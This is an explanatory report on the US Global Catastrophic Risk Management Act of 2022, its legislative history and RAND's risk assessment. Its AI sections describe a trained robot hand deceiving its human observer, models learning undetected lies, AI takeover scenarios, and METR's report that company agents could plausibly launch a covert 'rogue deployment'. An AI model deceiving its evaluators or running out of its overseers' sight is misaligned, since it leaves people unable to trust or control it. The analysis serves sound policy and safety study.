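# The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 and its assessments

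## What is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and how did it become law?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is a United States statute about disasters large enough to set back human civilization, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the eruption of a supervolcano. It gives work mainly to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the cabinet department responsible for protecting the country against terrorism, disasters and other threats at home, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that coordinates the federal response to disasters. Congress passed the Act as one small subtitle of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that sets funding levels and legal authorities for the US military. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*,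 Congress had by then reached agreement on such a bill 62 years in a row. That record makes the bill attractive to legislators who want to pass measures that might never get a vote of their own.

Under the Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator must assess global catastrophic risk, and the Secretary must report the results to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. They must also add an annex to existing federal disaster plans on how to keep civilians alive and supplied after a catastrophe. FEMA must then test the plan in an exercise, and the Secretary must send Congress recommendations and a report on the planning and the exercise. The provisions are in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), at sections 821 to 825 and in the accompanying notes.

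### From Senate bill to defence bill

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill, S. 4488, on 23 June 2022. It went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which Peters chaired and on which Portman was the senior Republican. A news release from Peters's office, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, gave new strains of disease, biotechnology accidents, supervolcanoes and solar flares as examples of such risks. The release called the bill the Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation Act, and some supporters called it a "Preparedness Act".

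Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House, H.R. 8574, on 28 July. It reached a subcommittee on emergency management the next day, and ProPublica's page tracking the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), lists no later action.

Outside Congress, Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, both former members of the House, argued for the bill in the trade outlet Breaking Defense. They pointed out that the health department prepares for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids and the State Department works on arms control, but that each agency has its own priorities and sense of urgency, and nobody had ever assessed these risks across the whole government. They emphasized that such an assessment could be used to review continuity-of-government plans, the arrangements for keeping constitutional government running through a disaster, from bunkers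 to emergency communications. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, also made a cost argument, comparing the more than $16 trillion that COVID-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House thought it needed to help prevent the next pandemic.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs took up the bill on 3 August. Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, offered a substitute, meaning a full replacement text. The committee adopted it and approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the committee's report on the bill, lists ten senators as present but, oddly, not Portman. The substitute incorporated technical drafting advice from federal agencies. It required the assessment every ten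 years instead of once, and it turned a free-standing national strategy into an annex to existing plans.

On 11 October Senator Jack Reed, on behalf of Peters and Portman, submitted a rewritten version as part of a long amendment to the defence bill. It comes first in the amendment as printed in the Congressional Record (2022), which also covers satellite cybersecurity, the security of houses of worship and the government's fleet of electric vehicles. By December the text had changed again and was part of the final defence bill, H.R. 7776. The House passed that bill on 8 December by 350 votes to 80, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Defense Policy Experts Applaud Passage of NDAA*. The Senate passed it on 15 December by 83 to 11, according to Mitchell's (2022) *Senate passes final version of defense policy bill carrying civilian and military cyber provisions*. The bill became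 law on 23 December.

The committee's report on S. 4488 is dated 13 December, between those two votes. It is the fullest official account of why the Act exists, but the House had already chosen a different text from the one the report explains.

### The committee's reasons and the cost estimate

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs argued that catastrophic events are unlikely and hard to foresee, but that their consequences are grave enough that the government should be better prepared. It cited weapons of mass destruction, catastrophic climate change and ecological collapse as examples, drawing on the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that publishes on such risks. It added pandemics, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes as natural catastrophes that call for a coordinated global response. Its one sentence on artificial intelligence described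 a "potential emerging risk" from technological advances, "such as artificial intelligence (AI), being abused" in a catastrophic way. Citing the National Intelligence Council, the intelligence community's centre for long-term analysis, the committee noted that preparing for unlikely, high-impact events is difficult and expensive, but that strategies for mitigating them can provide some resilience.

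The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, reported on the bill on 9 November. It expected no effect on direct spending (spending that doesn't need an annual vote) and an effect on revenues of between zero and $500,000 over ten years. It found no mandates on state governments or private companies. The office did not estimate discretionary costs, which Congress funds through yearly appropriations, so its figures are little guide to what the work would cost. Discretionary costs would include staff time, contracts with researchers and a national exercise.

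### How the law differs from the bill

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the official print of the bill as reported, shows the original June text struck through, followed by the August substitute. Comparing it with the October amendment and the law shows that the bill shrank in two steps.

| | Reported bill (August text) | Amendment of October | Law of December |
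|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the assessment | The President | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary and FEMA Administrator |
| Interagency committee | Yes, within 90 days | No | No |
| Report on continuity-of-government plans | Yes | No | No |
| Forecast of rising or falling risk | 30 years ahead | 30 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
| Review of intelligence collection and early warning | Yes | Yes | No |
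| Unclassified assessment and public strategy | Required | No clause | No clause |
| Rule against new authority for the Secretary | No | No | Yes |

The most important change is probably the shift in leadership from the President to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A President can direct every department to contribute, but the Secretary has to rely on the cooperation of the Pentagon and the Department of Energy. The reported bill would also have created a standing committee, co-chaired by a senior representative of the President and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience. The law instead requires the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator to coordinate with the "senior designees" of a list of officials.

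That list has sixteen named entries and a catch-all for anyone else they think appropriate. The first two are the National Security Adviser and the White House science office. The others are the departments of State, Justice, Energy, Health and Human Services, Commerce, the Interior, the Treasury, Defense and Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, the National Science Foundation, the US Agency for International Development and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Several entries also name specific offices, such as the FBI, the US Geological Survey and the Army Corps of Engineers.

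The reported bill included the Director of National Intelligence and the National Intelligence Council as members of the committee. Both had been removed by October, although the Council's work was one of the congressional committee's reasons for legislating. The chair of the Federal Reserve stayed on the list until October and was then removed. No version named the Department of Agriculture, even though food is the first item in the Act's definition of a "basic need". DHS may invite all of them under the catch-all provision but is not required to.

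The final law omits the continuity report, the only provision in the reported bill that tied a plan to the assessment's findings. That provision would have required the President to judge the government's continuity plans against the assessed risk within 180 days of the assessment. The annex has no such link, because its drafters must assume a catastrophe that has knocked out infrastructure and overwhelmed state governments, whatever the assessment concludes about which catastrophes are likely. DHS can therefore comply with the law without using either the assessment or the annex to inform the other.

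Neither the committee's report, which describes only the August revisions, nor the October amendment gives a reason for these changes. The shift may not have been widely noticed. On 8 December, *Sen. Rob Portman Details Homeland Security Provisions in FY23 NDAA* (Cooper, 2022) relayed the Senate panel's list of Portman's successes in the defence bill, a list that still included an interagency committee. A duty on a single department may have been easier to get into a defence bill than a new White House body, but this is only a guess.

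### The definitions

The Act relies mainly on four defined terms, which apply at different scales. The U.S. Code defines *global catastrophic risk* as the risk of events consequential enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The bill had "harm, set back, or destroy". Removing "destroy" probably changes little in practice, since an event that destroys civilization also harms it.

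By *existential risk*, the Act means the possibility that humanity dies out. This is narrower than the definitions used by the philosophers who popularized the term. Nick Bostrom, who introduced it in 2002, included both the annihilation of intelligent life originating on Earth and anything that would permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise defined an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover a collapse from which civilization never recovers and a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow, even if billions of people live on under it. The Act's definition excludes these outcomes, though they can still count as global catastrophes and so remain within the assessment. That category also includes disasters from which the world would recover within a few decades,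 so the Act's terms do not capture the distinction that matters most to Bostrom and Ord, between a setback and a permanent loss.

The third term, *global catastrophic and existential threats*, has a lower threshold than its name suggests. The bill defined it as threats that could cause significant harm to civilization at the global scale, its destruction, or human extinction. The law's definition omits extinction and the global scale, and covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". Federal law defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States, so on a literal reading, an attack that disabled the American power grid without affecting the rest of the world would qualify.

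The Act defines a *catastrophic incident* as a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", whether or not it has a sustained national impact. A very bad hurricane would qualify. The June bill had instead required the loss of several levels of critical infrastructure at once. The two "risk" terms govern the Act's assessment, which therefore covers dangers to the world. The term "catastrophic incident" governs the required plan for the American population, so the disasters it covers may be much smaller.

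### Artificial intelligence and the text

The Act does not mention artificial intelligence. Its examples of threats are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, collisions with asteroids or comets, and intentional or accidental threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". AI is covered only by the last of these, if at all. The same phrase appears in the June bill, the August substitute and the October amendment, so nobody removed AI between those versions.

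After the committee vote, the sponsors issued a release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, that listed "AI systems gone awry" first among events for which the government was unprepared. In the same release, Portman spoke of "runaway uses" of AI. The National Intelligence Council report that the committee relied on also lists "runaway AI", in a passage that Carson and Rogers quoted. The committee's own sentence on AI covers only abuse, meaning people putting AI to harmful ends, while the statutory phrase also covers accidents.

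The October package in the Congressional Record also contained an Advancing American AI Act, on how federal agencies should use the technology, so the drafters were not avoiding the term "AI" in legislation. The sponsors never explained why the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act used a general phrase instead. A general phrase has the advantage of also covering biotechnology and technologies not yet invented, but it leaves DHS to choose which technologies to examine. An assessment that examined some other technology instead of AI would not obviously have broken the law.

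### Limits on authority and money

The Act ends with two rules of construction, which govern how the statute is to be read. The first, already in the August substitute, preserves the FEMA Administrator's existing authority over civilian emergencies, which comes mainly from the Stafford Act, the basic federal disaster-relief law. The second appeared only in the final text. As worded in the U.S. Code, it denies the Secretary any new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate the development of the assessments and reports". The Secretary may therefore convene other departments and gather their contributions, but gains no power to compel them or to act on the assessment's findings. The exception also doesn't mention the annex, so, read strictly, the Act requires DHS to write that plan using only the powers it already had.

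The subtitle also authorizes no money. Congress usually funds a programme in two stages, first passing a law that authorizes spending and then an appropriation that provides it. An agency can pay for a task from its general budget without an authorization, but the task then competes for money with the agency's other work. Another measure in the October package, on helping communities prepare for technological hazards, had an authorization section. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act had no such section in any version from June to December.

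## How did RAND assess the six threats, and did it answer what Congress asked?

The Act authorized no money for the assessment. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security until 23 December 2023 to report to four congressional committees, and section 823 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code lists in detail what the report must include. The most demanding item is a set of expert estimates of "cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk in the next 30 years", with separate figures for how likely such a catastrophe is, from any cause, and how bad it would be.

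The Secretary must also estimate the likelihood and consequences of each of the most worrying threats, list all potential threats, including very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years, in numbers as well as words. The Act also requires technical and lay explanations, the limits of the assessment, ways to assess the risk better in future and, "as appropriate", recommendations for legislation. The Secretary must provide estimates for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but the requirement for a cumulative estimate has no such exception.

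### The commission and the method

DHS's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA commissioned the assessment from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy research organisation, runs for the department. The result was *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a book-length study by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024). RAND announced it in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter dated 31 October, ten months after the statutory deadline.

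Two weeks later, in *Global Existential Risks*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Pielke (2024) credited DHS with publishing the assessment and called one of its conclusions surprising. But the study is RAND's, and Willis and colleagues note at the front that their results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy".

The RAND team reviewed existing unclassified, non-sensitive literature, using keyword searches in databases of academic, government and private research. They did not survey experts themselves, so most of the expert estimates in the study come from earlier publications. They covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Where the Act refers to emerging technologies, they examined AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics.

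For each threat they looked at four kinds of consequence:

- mortality, to the nearest order of magnitude
- ecosystem instability, meaning damage to the natural systems that people depend on
- societal instability, meaning disruption of economies and governments
- reduced human capability, an idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that covers such things as bodily health and control over one's surroundings.

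RAND's researchers thought a death toll alone was too narrow a test, because an event that killed relatively few people could still bring down governments and stop society from functioning. They concentrated on direct effects and acknowledged that little is known about what happens afterward. They had medium confidence in their understanding of how humanity recovers from a catastrophe, since history offers some examples, but low confidence about how a catastrophe leads to the collapse of civilization or to extinction.

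They also asked where people could intervene, adapting a scheme by the risk analyst M. Granger Morgan. Governments can make an event less likely, disrupt how it does harm, reduce the severity of its effects, or improve response and recovery. Their example was a severe solar storm, which can knock out power grids. A society could rely less on electricity, shut grids down automatically when a warning comes, keep spare high-voltage transformers, or store enough food to last until the power returns.

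### Findings on the five threats other than AI

A supereruption throws out about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material or more. The most recent known one, at Taupō in New Zealand, happened about 26,500 years ago. Willis and colleagues put the average interval at roughly 15,000 years, but this figure is uncertain. Earlier studies of volcanic deposits gave intervals as long as 714,000 years, and the estimates fell as researchers allowed for deposits lost to erosion or not yet found. A separate method, which matches sulphur layers in ice from Greenland and Antarctica, gives 14,300 years.

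A supereruption would destroy everything within about 100 kilometres. The greater danger is sulphur in the stratosphere, which would cool the planet for one to three years and could kill hundreds of millions to billions of people, mostly through lost harvests. The team had low confidence in that toll because little peer-reviewed research supports it. They knew of no credible way to prevent a supereruption. Evacuation works for smaller eruptions. It saved an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 lives when Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991.

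The record is better for asteroids. An object about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, hits Earth about once a century. A 300-metre object could devastate a country and hits about once in 100,000 years, while a 3-kilometre object would have global effects and hits about once in ten million years. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids wider than a kilometre that could hit Earth, and none of them poses a risk for the next century or so. Comets are harder to detect in time, but a comet impact is less than 1% as likely as an asteroid impact. The team expected the asteroid risk to keep falling as detection and deflection improve.

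RAND reported estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. A large war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, in part through nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. RAND still thought extinction unlikely with present arsenals. In one worst case, fifty 15-kiloton weapons hit each city of at least 10 million people and send up less than 165 million tonnes of soot, compared with between 750 million and 2.5 billion tonnes from the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. But RAND expected the risk of war to grow as China expands its arsenal and arms control erodes.

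For climate change, the study gives a more than 90% chance that warming will exceed 2°C this century on current trends, and a chance of about 1% or less that it will exceed 4°C. The team considered 2°C catastrophic for some regions but not for the world. They found no published study that projected a single event killing a quarter of humanity, a threshold some researchers have proposed for a climate catastrophe. They were much less sure about compounding failures. Estimates of the yearly chance that harvests fail in several of the world's main growing regions at once range from 0.25% to 50%, depending on the regions and crops.

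The team gave no overall probability for a catastrophic pandemic. They estimated that natural pandemics could become two to four times as frequent by 2100, so one like COVID-19 might occur every 25 to 50 years. They judged natural outbreaks a greater danger than deliberate ones over the next decade, partly because scientists cannot yet predict how changes to a virus's genes will affect its spread and lethality. In one illustration, a quarter of the world's population catches a disease that kills 10% of those infected. That would mean 200 million deaths, but it would probably not threaten humanity's existence. They also quote Toby Ord, who put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30, against 1 in 10,000 for a natural one.

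Overall, RAND found that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade, although it could not tell by how much AI would change that risk. It attributed the trend to technological change, the state of international governance, failures in human development and interactions among the hazards. This judgement covers the total risk but gives only a direction, so a reader cannot tell whether the total has risen from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 21%.

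### The chart and the recommendations

Willis and colleagues then placed the risks on a chart, with the geographic extent of the consequences on one axis and the quality of the evidence on the other. Some threats appear more than once. For example, the chart separates an eruption's local effects from its effects on the global atmosphere, and it plots small, medium and large asteroids separately. The positions are the team's qualitative judgements, so the chart is more useful for sorting risks than for ranking them.

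Two of the five recommendations follow from this sorting. They are to develop plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate, and to adapt planning where research cannot remove the uncertainty. The other three are to build comprehensive assessments into the management of these risks, to expand and coordinate federally funded research, and to expand international dialogue and collaboration. All five are addressed to "the United States and other countries". None, as worded in the summary, specifies an agency, a sum of money or a deadline.

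### Why the team did not centre on probabilities

The team expected some readers to look for probabilities but gave two reasons for not emphasizing them. First, the evidence is sparse, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and ancient, and scientists understand extreme climate change poorly. The team considered using a set procedure to obtain probabilities from experts, known as structured elicitation, but thought it would probably be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks. Second, they argued that the six threats arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed. They preferred to ask how each threat could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is.

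This is a sensible choice for emergency planning. The Act's annex has to assume that a catastrophe has already happened, and for a planner deciding how much food to store, how long harvests would fail matters more than how often volcanoes erupt. But an official dividing a budget between asteroid telescopes and vaccine research needs some idea of the odds, and the division will imply an estimate even if the experts decline to give one.

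These reasons look weaker when compared with the statute. Congress asked for expert estimates, which are most useful when there is too little data to calculate a frequency, and for a description of the uncertainties in the estimates for particular threats. The "feasible and credible" exception may excuse a missing estimate for a single threat when evidence is sparse, but it does not cover the cumulative estimate. The Secretary must separately explain what limits the assessment, but that explanation does not replace the estimate. The argument about unlike processes would be a good objection to a report that contained only a number, but Congress also wanted an account of each risk's "qualitative character".

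The best case for elicitation comes from forecasting research, some of which Willis and colleagues reprint. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on shorter-term questions. The experts put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 3.4%, and the superforecasters at 0.83%. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 9%, that a catastrophe from any cause would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. These last figures are close to the cumulative estimate Congress wanted, and they were in print more than a year before RAND's study.

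Such forecasts deserve much less trust than estimates of how often asteroids hit Earth. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, and skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over. The two groups also differed about sevenfold on the chance that nuclear war causes extinction by 2100 (0.55% against 0.074%). But that disagreement is informative, and a range with a named source is better than no figure. The team seem to have accepted this in their climate chapter, which reprints experts' estimates that the Greenland ice sheet has a 15% to 90% chance of disintegrating under moderate warming.

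### An illustrative 30-year estimate

A rough calculation shows what a cumulative estimate might have looked like. Most of the inputs are RAND's, but the arithmetic is not, and it assumes constant yearly rates. With one supereruption every 15,000 years, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 0.2%. For a 300-metre asteroid strike, it is about 0.03%. At the high end of the published range, nuclear war has an 80% chance of happening in a century. That means a 20% chance of avoiding it for a century and a 62% chance of avoiding it for 30 years (0.2 to the power of 0.3), so the chance of war within 30 years is about 38%. At the low end of the range, it is close to zero.

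The total for these three threats therefore ranges from about 0.2% to 38%, and nuclear war accounts for almost all of the spread. Doubling the rate of supereruptions would hardly change the upper figure.

The 80% figure is hard to trace. The highest figure in the nuclear chapter's table of estimates is about 54%, for a large-scale nuclear war by 2100. It follows from the mathematician Martin Hellman's central estimate of about 1% a year, which implies about 26% over 30 years. Hellman's range went up to 3% a year, which would give about 90% by 2100, so the 80% may come from that range.

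A nuclear war also need not be a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues note that one fought only in space, or within a small theatre, might directly kill few people or none. Replacing the 38% with the tournament's forecasts of nuclear *catastrophe* by 2050, which cover a slightly shorter period, cuts the nuclear figure more than tenfold. The asteroid figure has the same problem, since a 300-metre object would devastate a country but not the world. For a 3-kilometre object, the chance over 30 years is about 0.0003%, and probably lower, because astronomers have ruled out impacts from most large asteroids.

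Pandemics could also change the total, depending on the threshold for counting them. If one like COVID-19 comes every 25 to 50 years, the chance of at least one in 30 years is between 45% and 70%. One definition that the team used alongside other measures requires more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. COVID-19 caused about 7 million recorded deaths, but it would still meet this definition if the $16 trillion cost cited by the Federation of American Scientists is roughly right. A useful cumulative estimate would therefore need a stated threshold as well as a range. It could still have shown Congress that nuclear war and pandemics add far more to the total than volcanoes and asteroids do.

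### The study against the statute

| What the Act requires | Did RAND supply it? | What the study contains |
|---|---|---|
| Expert estimates of cumulative risk over 30 years | No | A judgement that the total is rising, with no combined figure |
| Separate estimates for the main threats, where feasible | In part | Figures for eruptions, impacts and warming, a very wide range for nuclear war, and no overall figure for pandemics or AI |
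| A comprehensive list of threats | No | Six threats |
| Technical and lay explanations | Yes | A chapter on each threat, with an overview table |
| Limits on the assessment and how to overcome them | Mostly | Uncertainties for each threat and suggestions for research |
| A ten-year forecast in words and numbers | In part | The expected direction for most threats, with few numbers |
| Proposals for better assessment in future | In part | General recommendations on assessment and research |
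| Recommendations for legislation, as appropriate | No | None among the five recommendations |

The study is strongest where it explains the individual threats. RAND also published a 12-page brief by Espinosa, Lathrop and colleagues, which helps meet the requirement for lay explanations.

Some of the gaps probably began with what FEMA asked RAND to do. Willis and colleagues list the tasks from the Act that they undertook to meet that request. The list includes estimates for each threat and a ten-year outlook, but not a cumulative estimate, a comprehensive list of threats or proposals for legislation, so FEMA may not have asked for those.

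The missing list of threats also reflects a misreading of the Act. The team wrote that the Act had "narrowly identified" the six threats, but it gives them as examples and separately calls for a comprehensive list. The team used a solar storm to explain its method but did not assess that threat, although Senator Peters's office had named solar flares as a reason for the bill.

The lack of legislative proposals is easier to excuse, because the Act requires them only "as appropriate" and a research contractor is not the obvious source of a department's requests to Congress. The Secretary is responsible for reporting, so DHS could have added all three missing items in its own report.

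## What did the assessment conclude about AI, and does that conclusion still hold?

Willis and colleagues included AI in the assessment by counting it as one of the Act's "emerging technologies". Their AI chapter follows the Act's distinction between intentional and accidental threats. It covers people who use AI to do harm and AI systems that cause harm nobody intended.

The chapter's central claim is that AI differs from the other five threats because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". While an asteroid or a virus kills people directly, AI makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire", mainly those that depend on human decisions. AI could also reduce some dangers, for example by speeding up vaccine development, so the team wanted governments to weigh its harms against its benefits.

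This is a useful way to view nuclear command systems or power grids, where the danger existed long before AI, but it fits badly with an AI takeover, which could not happen without AI. The team seem to have noticed this problem. Their last chapter says AI might eventually "pose entirely unique new risks", and their chart of evidence and geographic extent has a separate entry for unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks but pursues goals they did not want. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) likewise describes AI as both worsening existing risks and creating new ones.

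### Misuse and misaligned systems

In the chapter's main example of misuse, researchers in 2022 took a model designed to find new medicines, changed its objective to reward toxicity, and obtained candidate molecules for chemical weapons. Making the molecules would have been a separate barrier. Attackers can also exploit AI systems that other people rely on. In one experiment, researchers put stickers on a stop sign and an autonomous vehicle's vision system failed to recognize it.

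Misalignment begins because it is hard to write down exactly what people want. Developers usually train a system on a stand-in for the real goal, and the system may satisfy the stand-in without achieving the goal. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball, rewarding it whenever a human observer judged that it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like success to the observer. Training a system to be honest raises the same problem, because trainers can punish only the lies they detect, so the system may learn to lie without being caught.

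Systems can also fail in conditions unlike those in their training data. Facial-analysis programs trained mostly on lighter-skinned faces misclassified up to 35.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Developers may not discover such errors until after release, because they often cannot tell how a system arrived at its output.

### How AI could lead to a catastrophe

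For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues thought it unlikely that an AI system would launch a weapon by itself. They worried more about a decision-support system that wrongly reports an incoming strike and leads a human commander to retaliate. For pandemics, they cited a study in which a language model suggested a cover story for acquiring a dangerous pathogen, but they added that an attacker would need laboratory equipment as well as information.

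In the assessment's environmental example, an AI system maximizes farm output and speeds up deforestation because its objective gives forests no value. The assessment rates AI about as likely as humans to cause a global environmental catastrophe, a likelihood "which seems high as it is". This is surprisingly strong, given that the climate chapter does not treat the warming it projects for this century as a global catastrophe.

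For infrastructure, the team described a scenario in which attackers send fake discount offers to electricity customers, shifting demand into peak hours and causing blackouts that reach hospitals. They also cited a real case from finance, in which faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day in 2012. One of the team's definitions of a global catastrophe requires $10 trillion in damage, more than 20,000 times that loss. To reach that scale, such a failure would have to spread through many connected systems, and the team thought the outcome would depend more on the weaknesses of those systems than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

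The last possibility is human disempowerment. A superintelligent AI might pursue goals that conflict with human ones, take power and resources from people, and be too capable for them to stop. The team called this a recurring theme of science fiction that academics and government leaders had recently begun to discuss.

### The judgements and the surveys

In the chapter's two main judgements, the team found "inadequate evidence to suggest that the added dynamics" AI brings to existing dangers "would lead to global catastrophic risks" within the study's 30-year period, and "no compelling evidence" that disempowerment "could occur in the next 30 years".

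The same chapter describes the risk as deeply uncertain, meaning that experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. The team gave no probability of their own but reported four earlier sets of estimates. Three came from surveys of AI researchers, who estimated the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, such as extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016 (352 respondents), 2% in 2019 (296 respondents to a slightly different survey) and 5% in 2022 (559 respondents). In the fourth, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 5%.

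The team treated these figures as "a window into how the AI community views AI risk" and as a reason for more research. Some caution is justified, since people who build AI are not necessarily good forecasters, and the three surveys of researchers set no deadline. But the 2050 estimate falls inside the Act's 30-year period, and the team did not explain how to reconcile it with the team's own judgement. If the estimate were right, an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be about 25 times as likely as a supereruption within 30 years, based on RAND's own figure for eruptions.

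The study is also inconsistent about the next decade. A table in its last chapter marks the AI risk as "increasing", but the accompanying text says it is "difficult to determine anticipated changes in risk with any confidence". The table had a category for uncertain trends, but the team didn't use it for any of the six threats. Perhaps they meant that the risk will probably rise by an unknown amount, which is how their summary reads. In that case, the table is right about the direction and the text is too cautious.

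### Does a lack of evidence support the 30-year statement?

Failing to find evidence of a danger is a reason to doubt the danger only if a search would probably have found some. Astronomers can be fairly relaxed about large asteroids because they have searched for them and found most of them. Nobody in 2023 could have surveyed the AI systems of 2050 in the same way.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a large asteroid is on course to hit Earth, and a telescope survey would detect such an asteroid 95% of the time. If the survey finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.3%. Now suppose the same person thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI takeover within 30 years. Researchers in 2023 might have had a 90% chance of finding no compelling evidence if a takeover were coming, and a 99% chance if it were not. Finding none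 then lowers the probability only to about 4.6%.

Willis and colleagues warned in a footnote elsewhere in the study that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability". They called the likelihood of a takeover over a longer period, such as 100 years, "unknowable" because nobody can predict how technology will change, but they did not explain why 30 years should be much easier to predict. For the 30-year statement, they cited an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether the apparently sudden "emergent abilities" of language models are a mirage. Neither supports the statement very well, because an AI system would not have to be conscious to take control, and even gradual progress could greatly advance AI in 30 years.

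Read literally, the statement describes the evidence and makes no forecast, and in 2024 that description was defensible. The team complained that accounts of takeover were "thought exercises", and researchers who took the danger seriously had a similar complaint. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) responds to the lack of step-by-step accounts of how present systems could come to threaten humanity by mapping some out. But an official could easily read "no compelling evidence" as "it won't happen before the 2050s", which the chapter gives no grounds for believing.

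### Later evidence on capability

RAND's researchers ran their database searches on 11 September 2023. Their chapter described existing AI as "narrow", with each system working in a single domain, and reported an open debate about whether progress would slow as data and computing power ran short. One argument against a slowdown was that AI systems might begin to improve themselves.

The strongest later evidence on this debate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and interviewed about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration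 to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning.

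In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought the company had already crossed it. Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, but the debate used to be about whether anything of the kind could happen in 30 years.

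AI has also become more capable of cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. This evidence strengthens the chapter's case about infrastructure, which had relied mostly on hypothetical attacks.

The evidence on biology is more reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. This supports the RAND team's view that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best, and it did not test how much AI can help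 trained biologists.

All of this evidence concerns capability. A more capable system could do more damage if people lost control of it, but none of these findings shows that people will lose control.

### Later evidence on loss of control

The most direct evidence on control comes from an earlier METR study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without humans knowing.

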